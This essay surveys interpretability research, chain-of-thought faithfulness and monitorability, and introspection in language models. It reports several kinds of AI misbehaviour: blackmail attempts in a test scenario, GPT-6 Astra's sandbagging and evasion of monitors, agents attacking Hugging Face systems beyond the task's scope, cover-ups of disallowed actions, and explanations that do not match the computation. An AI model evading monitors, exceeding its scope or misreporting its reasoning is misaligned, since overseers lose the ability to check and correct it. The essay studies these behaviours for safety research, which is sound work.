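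The lens also provides better evidence of planning in verse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with a line ending in "coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" at every token, the ending became "morning light". The model had also changed the word before the rhyme to fit, and an edit that only made "light" more likely wouldn't explain that.

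### What bypasses the lens

The model doesn't use these words for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text.

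So the model must hold the information about the language in a form that the lens doesn't show. The words found by the lens generally mattered for reporting something or combining several facts, and much less for routine processing. When the researchers removed the most active words at each token, the model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer many multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost all the questions with an unspoken intermediate step.

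The researchers compare this division with global workspace theory, in which a person becomes conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the theory by contrasting planning where to go shopping with adjusting one's posture. The comparison concerns how the model uses information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

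The researchers also used the lens on the blackmail scenario. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, and in 71% of them it said the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model said this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13.

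This is decent evidence that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour. It can't have been the only reason, because the model still refused in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The removed words also included "experiment", "hypoth" and "simulate", so the change may have affected more than the model's awareness of tests.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept like "prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions for a model in a document, appears as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how the words relate to one another, which is a serious omission when studying a system that is supposed to understand people's beliefs and motives. If it finds "tenant", "burglar" and "afraid", the model may represent that the tenant fears a burglar or that the burglar fears the tenant.

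The researchers can make no sense of some lists, and the lens reveals almost nothing useful in roughly the first third of the layers. A model might also carry out a harmful behaviour that practice has made routine without using these words, just as it continues a Spanish text without using them.

Some words that make sense are easy to misread too. In a case like the rigged sum, the lens found "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong answer. The word probably reflected the model's instructions, which said that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but it could be mistaken for evidence of a plan to deceive.

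Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study. One was Neel Nanda, who led the study of the addition network and now leads a team at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), he reports that he reproduced the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, which makes them less likely to be peculiar to Claude. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise false alarms. Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire called it "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts*.

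### How much of the behaviour is explained?

Natural language autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in a model's activations, but that doesn't show that they explain the same share of what the model does. Variance measures how much the numbers in an activation differ from one input to another, and some of those differences may have little effect on the output.

The results from the lens show that variance can be a misleading measure of importance. The lens's words account for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation patterns for particular concepts into a part that the lens can express, which held only 6% or 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the part that the lens can express put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. So the 20% to 40%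 of variance that a natural language autoencoder fails to recover could include information that is decisive for the model's answers.

An autoencoder that recovers more variance doesn't always produce better descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared autoencoders for three Claude models, and the one for Opus 4.6 recovered the least variance but did best on four of five tests of how informative its descriptions were. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

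None of these studies reports what percentage of a model's behaviour its method explains. Their success rates can't be combined to estimate that percentage, because the researchers chose tasks with an intermediate step to look for, such as a planned rhyme or an unnamed animal. Most requests to a chat assistant have no single hidden word that would determine the answer.

The methods also differ in what they explain. Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables in a model's computation and finding the algorithm that uses them, and says the lens finds variables. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders also mostly find variables. Attribution graphs come closer to showing the algorithm, but only for one output at a time. Anthropic says its interpretability team concentrated on mapping mechanisms in its early work and now increasingly applies its methods to real models. This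 can be worthwhile even when the mechanism is not fully understood. In the audits of Opus 4.6, for example, researchers found the faulty training data without a full account of how the model chose its language.

If a model refused to help the tenant at the locked door, a developer could use these methods to look for a concept such as "burglar", then replace it with "tenant" to test whether the refusal depended on it. This could explain part of that one refusal, but the developer might still not know how the model arrived at "burglar" or whether it would refuse the next tenant for the same reason.

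## Can a model explain itself?

A developer who wants to know why a model refused to help the tenant could also ask it. The model will write a fluent answer within seconds, whereas tracing its computation on even a short prompt can take a researcher hours. Whether the answer can replace the tracing depends on where the model gets it from.

### 36 plus 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the study of the couplet about the rabbit, also asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to add 36 and 59. They used an attribution graph to trace how it arrived at 95, and found two routes that ran in parallel:

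- A rough route went from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92".
- An exact route went from "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to "the sum ends in 5".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn that method at school, but the graph showed a different one.

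The exact route has a causal effect on what the model writes. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in a list of academic references, where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal. The answer was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model answered 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation and the calculation differ because the model learned them separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and to do them through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate. Neither kind of learning requires the explanation to match the calculation. If the same is true of refusals, a model that mistook the tenant for a burglar because of a turn of phrase might give the reason a person would give for refusing.

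Researchers usually have nothing to check the reasons a model gives for its answers against. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

The model explained its sum after it had answered, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads it while writing the rest. A network has a fixed number of layers for each token, so on a long problem it often has to write down intermediate results to build on them. In that case the answer depends on the written steps. But a model can also settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it.

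Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes cases where Claude's explanation appeared to match its computation and cases where it didn't. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the user hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to it. The missing trace is weak evidence that Claude's explanation was false, because the method shows only part of what the model computes. The backward reasoning is stronger evidence because the researchers could see it in the features.

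Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought without looking inside the model. They cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which models still reached the correct answer after such changes. That suggests the answer didn't depend on the text, though a model might also have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. If the answer changes, it depended on the text, but the text may still leave out why the model took that line of reasoning.

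Contradictions can reveal such omissions. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse. If it gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument must be wrong, and something other than these arguments may be pushing it towards "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

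### Planting a hint

To measure how often a model leaves out a cause, researchers need to know the cause, so they plant one. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, did this with hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a similar design on 12 open models:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
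3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the answer as influenced.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

According to Young, the 2025 study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The study also found that models that had learned during reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

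In Young's own tests, the rates ranged from 40% to 90%, with an average of 70%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier rate, but this doesn't show that it became more honest. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies judged acknowledgement slightly differently.

The judging method makes a large difference. Young's main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method first searched for key phrases, such as a mention of the professor, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

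| What the hint was | Model as judge | Key phrases first |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| An answer from a leaked key | 79% | 88% |

Models were bad at acknowledging the professor's influence when measured by the first method, but almost always acknowledged it when measured by the second. Both results could be right, because a model can mention the hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. For example, it may write that the professor favours B, say that it will work the problem out for itself, and then arrive at B.

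The low rate in the first row may also be partly due to chance. Some answers might have switched to the hinted option anyway, simply because the prompt was different, and in those cases the model would have no influence from the hint to report. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with that hint, compared with 3,232 with the leaked key. If 4% of all answers would have switched anyway, those 239 cases would be more than a third of the changed answers in the first row, but only 7% of those in the last.

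Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, using a rough keyword search. About 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but final answers are often short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

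### Watching for harmful plans

A chain of thought can be useful even when it leaves out some of the causes of a model's behavior. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that an observer can identify particular things about its actions, such as whether it will cause harm. If a model writes out a plan to delete somebody's files, a monitor can stop it, even if the text doesn't mention a professor's influence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring as promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile.

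Chain-of-thought monitoring could fail if models learn to control what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this control. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the monitors in sabotage tasks.

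These tests show what Astra can do when asked, not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and says it found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. But a harmless chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model could have produced it while doing something harmful. The decline has continued in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

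Monitoring could also fail if models need less written reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written tokens. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning.

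OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control the chain when they write one. Models that predicted text better could do more reasoning without a chain, as could models with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over the chain. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

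Developers may be able to counteract this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. It improved monitoring in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor because of other training. However, a chain of thought that ends with "so I should refuse" whenever the model refuses is perfectly informative about the refusal, even if it doesn't give the true reason. This training therefore seems more useful for predicting what a model will do than for explaining why.

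### Noticing an inserted concept

The hint experiments use causes that appear in the prompt. To test whether a model can report something in its own activations, researchers need to know what is there, which they can ensure by putting it there themselves. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025.

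Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. While it answered, he steered it towards a concept such as "bread". The model succeeded only if it reported an injected thought, named the right concept and wrote coherently. It also had to report the injection before naming the concept, because otherwise it could have written about bread first and inferred from its own text that something was odd.

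Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The injections didn't increase the number of yes answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model say yes.

In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model wrote that it had detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Its ability to notice injected concepts therefore seems to depend heavily on being told what to look for.

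In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he also injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its answer must therefore have depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text. The answer was still false, because Lindsey had written the word. A model's report about its intention can thus depend on its internal state and still be wrong about what caused the behaviour.

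Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the main result in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, but found that large open models can notice an injection without reliably identifying the concept. When the models were wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things such as apples. This fits Lindsey's finding that Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought when he added a strong random vector with no known meaning. The models may detect that something is unusual and then often guess what it is.

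*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was responding as the assistant it had learned to be in later training. Lindsey likewise found that models without that training couldn't do the task. So the ability seems to depend heavily on how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it may differ between companies' models.

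### Asking a second network

Instead of asking the model about itself, researchers can train another network to answer for it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has an encoder that picks out concepts from the model's activations, and a decoder that answers questions about them in words. The encoder computes

a′ = W₂ × top₁₆(W₁a + b)

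where a is the activation at one token, and W₁, W₂ and b are numbers that the encoder learns. W₁a + b gives a strength for each of 32,768 concepts, top₁₆ keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns them back into a vector for the decoder.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder to predict text. The model read a passage, the encoder received the activations from the last 16 tokens, and the decoder predicted the next 16. Then they trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumed about its users. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't choose concepts to suit a particular answer. The decoder receives only the chosen concepts, so researchers can inspect what it based its answer on.

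The researchers compared this with self-report by asking the model for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and giving it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder mentioned the hint much more often than the model did. But the decoder did best when the researchers removed its limit of 16 concepts, and its answer could then no longer be checked against a short list.

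The comparison is not entirely fair. The word "top-secret" may have encouraged the model to hide the hint, so its false answer doesn't prove that it couldn't report the hint. The decoder also read activations from the message containing the hint, so it could have detected the hint without detecting that the model used it. A better test would include hints that the model receives but doesn't use.

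The decoder also named injected concepts much more often than the model did. The model was small, and a larger one might report on itself better.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to check an explanation of a refusal. When the model refused harmful requests, it usually said it was concerned about the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts, but also full stops and references to future events. The researchers didn't remove the concept to see whether the refusals stopped.

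The evidence is better for one of the model's mathematical mistakes. The model often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and in about 30% of cases the decoder's output described it as considering times and dates. As dates, 9/11 comes after 9/9. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake. Without such a test, a decoder's answer is only a hypothesis, and decoders can invent details, as natural language autoencoders do.

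### People explain themselves badly too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, without observing the cause in themselves.

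Claude's explanation of its sum looks similar. People and models both draw on other people's explanations, but a person's mind works much like the minds of those people, whereas a model may have reached its answer by a method that none of them uses. Common beliefs about human behaviour are therefore likely to be a worse guide to a model's behaviour than to a shopper's.

The comparison also fails when a chain of thought helps produce the answer. The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a model may be unable to reach the answer without its written steps.

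Researchers can also test models in ways they can't test shoppers. They can run the same model again without the hint, and they can insert a concept and train the model to report it. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) did the latter with a model of 7 billion weights, which then correctly named some concepts that had not appeared in the training. Such training needs examples with known answers, which injected concepts provide. Nobody has known answers for why a model refused the tenant, so it is unclear whether a model trained to report injected concepts would also give the true reason for its refusal.

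## Is our understanding of AI falling behind AI's understanding of us?

Language models can give false reasons for their answers and can infer things about users that nobody has told them. *A narrowing window to understand AI*, an editorial published in the journal Science on 4 June 2026, warns that AI's understanding of people is growing while people's understanding of AI shrinks. It was written by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL.

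### The editorial's argument

Horvitz and West begin with AI systems that help design and improve other AI systems. Over repeated cycles, performance may rise while people understand less about what produces it. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, concludes from this that systems that help build others should also generate documentation, explanations and tools for examining the result.

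Horvitz and West also expect trouble from AI agents that communicate with one another. If developers optimise the agents only for efficiency, their messages may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. The agents would still coordinate well, but people could no longer follow them, a problem termed "interactional opacity". Horvitz and West recommend studying groups of these agents closely and encouraging forms of communication that people can read.

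The asymmetry comes from assistants that a person uses for a long time. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz and West think such assistants could capture "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". An assistant optimised for approval could then learn to remove all friction, and its user might slowly become less curious and less sceptical. Horvitz and West want developers to supplement benchmarks with tests that resemble real use, and to keep human agency as a central goal. They think partial understanding can be enough to catch a risk early, so they don't ask anyone to understand every parameter.

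### Which parts rest on measurement

The text is an editorial and doesn't report an experiment. Researchers have tested some of its claims elsewhere, with mixed results.

The worry about benchmarks is well supported. Horvitz and West write that models increasingly recognise evaluations and may give the answers evaluators expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such recognition in most of the evaluations they examined.

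The evidence on agents supports only part of the claim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. In terse but readable reasoning quoted by Axios, one agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope but that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". The outside investigators had so much evidence to examine that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". People can evidently lose track of a group of agents even while the agents still use human language.

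The claim about people's hidden motives has the weakest support. Models do form assumptions about their users, but the best models in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues failed to learn whether a player was greedy. That experiment lasted only a few rounds, and an assistant that reads someone's messages for a year would have far more evidence. It might do much better, but that is only a prediction by Horvitz and West.

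They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Pettersen cites research by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which people with more confidence in generative AI tools put less critical effort into their tasks. The teams that study models' internals at the leading AI companies show no such loss of interest.

### Measuring two kinds of understanding

We can't tell whether our understanding of AI is falling behind AI's understanding of us, because we have no common scale for measuring both. We score a decoder by the percentage of users whose gender it identifies correctly, and an autoencoder by the percentage of variance in a model's activations that it recovers. The difference between those percentages would be meaningless. We could have people predict a model's choices and the model predict theirs, but the scores would depend on how hard each set of choices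 was to predict.

Our understanding of AI can grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of what there is to understand. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He adds that even a small model may have a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3%. If researchers found 150 million features in a later model that had 10 billion, they would know five times as many as before, but only 1.5% of the total.

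Better models can also bring better tools. A natural language autoencoder, for example, can draw on the knowledge of the model it describes. Tools also improve through changes in method, as with the new version of the Jacobian lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe in *Circuits Updates* (2026). The original lens averages over text positions, some of which add mostly noise. To address this, the new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and in practice discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though Anthropic's team presents such updates as preliminary.

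Meanwhile, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Researchers may therefore learn less from the chain of thought, one of the easiest ways to follow a model, even though they can now read more from activations than they could a year ago.

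### From 2% of neurons to 70%

Studying the same model twice is a better test of whether the explained share is rising. Nick Cammarata did this with GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7% of them. In October 2026, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he estimated from a random sample of 500 neurons that about 70% have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

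The sample is large enough that chance would move the figure by only about 4 points either way. The definition of "one main meaning" matters much more. Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both animals' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long taken it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

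This correction is convincing because it predicts responses that "faces and cars" would not. Another of his examples is less clear. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed.

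Cammarata's preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger open model, gave an even higher figure of nearly 90%, which suggests that larger models aren't always harder to read. But the check counted "neuron poles" rather than whole neurons, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the technical paper hadn't been published when the essay appeared.

None of these percentages measures how much of a model's behaviour we understand. Nanda points out that a neuron for pointed objects, when active together with one for socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and we can't tell what a pair does from the labels of its individual neurons.

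Some earlier progress in understanding AI models has also turned out to be illusory, so researchers can explain less of them than they had thought. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls the excitement of 2023, when researchers found combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for clear concepts, such as God. By 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and the combination for God turned out to respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text or to text with no apparent connection to God.

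### Who checks the labels?

Cammarata worked with modern AI tools, as do most researchers who label features in bulk. Checking 30 million labels at one minute each would take one person about 250 years of full-time work, so people check samples instead.

Checking a sample of labels can show how often they are wrong, but it leaves most of the wrong ones unidentified. If 1% are wrong, a check of 1,000 labels will find about 10 mistakes, and roughly 300,000 will remain in the full set. Those mistakes hardly matter for a general picture of the model, but they matter a lot to someone who wants to be sure that no feature for deceiving users is labeled "polite phrasing".

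Horvitz and West's proposal that AI systems should explain the systems they help to build faces the same difficulty. An AI system that redesigns a network could explain its changes as plausibly, and as wrongly, as Claude Haiku 3.5 explained how it did its sum. Its explanations would be useful if people could test them, for example by undoing one change and checking whether performance drops as predicted. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety methods, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models "is starting to get really hard", according to Axios.

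### Suspicious or cautious?

People who want to know a language model's goals also face the inverse problem of inferring motives from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone cannot rule out any motive applies to language models as well as to people.

Suppose a model refuses to tell someone how to open a locked door. Let p be the probability it gives to the person being a burglar, H the weight it gives to the harm of helping a burglar, and B the weight it gives to the benefit of helping a tenant. If it weighs these sensibly, it refuses when

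p × H > (1 − p) × B

A model that puts the chance of a burglar at 50% refuses when H is larger than B, while one that puts it at 10% refuses only when H is more than nine times B. The same refusal could therefore come from a suspicious model with ordinary priorities or a trusting model that is extremely cautious about burglary. It could also come from a model whose only goal is to look safe to its evaluators.

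Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made part of this problem manageable by telling the models what to aim for. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some asked how likely something was, such as that the patient had the disease, and others asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all the answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

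log odds of saying yes = α + β × log odds of z

where α and β are fitted separately for each question. For highly capable models, a belief inferred from some of the answers put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, simply asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief.

So people can predict at least some decisions of a capable model by treating it as having beliefs. But the formula also allows a version of the contrarian at the drinks machine. If we replace z with 1 − z and reverse the sign of β, every predicted decision stays the same. Under this interpretation, the model believes that the sick patients are healthy and prefers to test patients it believes are healthy.

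Smolin and Wilder exclude this by requiring β to be positive and by tying z to the probabilities the model states. Both assumptions are sensible in a study of kidney disease, but the second holds only if the model reports its beliefs honestly, which a developer looking for deception cannot take for granted. They also point out that a single number could encode any behaviour if there were no restrictions on how beliefs lead to actions.

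Some of the answers show how hard it is to separate aims from other causes even when the instructions state the aim. In one version of the task, the model gains 2 points if it says yes and the event occurs, and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Saying yes pays off on average when

2p − (1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above one third. Weaker models often required a higher probability for such a bet than for a decision with the same threshold in other words. They may be averse to risk, or they may be bad at following the instructions. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether this is irrational, and the difference largely disappeared in the strongest model they examined, GPT-5.6 Terra.

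They also found that a belief can depend on the conversation as well as on the model. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had written. A developer who learns what one copy of a model believes may therefore be wrong about another copy with the same weights.

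Access to the internals helps researchers distinguish the suspicious model from the cautious one. They could look for p in the model's representation of its user, lower it without changing the request, and see whether the model still refuses. They can't do this to a person, and a chat assistant can't do it to the tenant to find out why they are asking. In this respect, people are better placed to understand the model than the model is to understand them.

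The result would still depend on what the researchers had changed. Holmov and colleagues' direction for adversarial intent may partly represent how harmful a request is, in which case lowering it would reduce H as well as p. Even if researchers measured H correctly for questions about doors, they would not know how the model weighs harm when it has access to a company's servers, or whether any single quantity plays that role in both situations.

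### A scan for AI models

Amodei's essay is the best-known argument that people can still catch up. He traces many of AI's risks to the opacity of the models. For example, developers can't rule out that a model will deceive people, because they can't see what would cause it to. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again.

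In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He would bet strongly on a reliable scan of AI models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he recommends more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips, so that democracies could use part of their lead to work on interpretability. He says they may be able to do this, but not whether they would.

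The essay also gives a nearer date, with a company goal that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Japan Today misread this, reporting that he was optimistic that the key to fully deciphering AI would be found within two years. Anh Nguyen of Auburn University told the same outlet that tools to reliably detect biases and harmful intentions were possible by 2027.

The deadline has not passed, but events up to December 2026 give some idea of whether the forecast is on track. In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. Lindsey now lists cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team helps investigate these incidents, so its tools have become useful for diagnosis, as Amodei hoped.

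However, investigating an incident is easier than scanning a model before release, because investigators know which conversation to examine and what went wrong in it. Lindsey's team is still working towards catching unwanted behaviour as it happens. The goal for 2027 therefore looks ambitious, while the bet on 5 to 10 years remains open.

Amodei compares AI progress to a bus that we can't stop but can steer. In *intentional design*, Goodfire replies that the situation is worse, because the driver is looking into a fogged-up mirror and steers only once every few hours. The company is developing ways to use interpretability during training so that developers can correct a model as it learns. It also makes its money from interpretability, so it has a reason to judge present methods inadequate and its own promising.

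Eliezer Yudkowsky had already raised a problem with this kind of steering in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*. Penalising a model in training whenever a detector finds a bad thought partly makes bad thoughts rarer and partly makes them harder to detect. A developer can avoid some of this by using the detector only to find the cause of a bad thought. Anthropic did this when Opus 4.6 guessed that some users were Russian, and searching for the faulty training data did not teach the model to hide its guess. But a company that keeps retraining until the detector finds nothing is selecting for models that pass the detector, even if it never uses the detector in training.

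Yudkowsky also argued that knowing a model is planning something terrible doesn't tell anyone how to build an equally powerful model that isn't. Amodei expects developers to be able to fix the problems a scan of the model finds, but Yudkowsky doubts they would know how. He and Nate Soares concluded in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers must stop building more powerful AI.

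### Does anyone need the whole mechanism?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability on other grounds in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubted that a system as complex as a large model has a short explanation, and they argued that years of work on the small parts of models had produced little of practical use. They recommended instead that researchers start by studying and controlling patterns across the whole network that correspond to something people care about, such as honesty.

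Amodei partly answers this question in his essay by arguing that the matter isn't all-or-nothing, because every advance helps developers diagnose more problems. Evidence since then partly supports both sides. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to detect lies with maps of features generally did no better than simpler methods, but other internal methods have found causes that behavioural tests had missed.

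Researchers in the field have moved somewhat closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had stopped focusing on ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose problems where their skills give them an advantage and a solution would directly help powerful AI go well. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand networks towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

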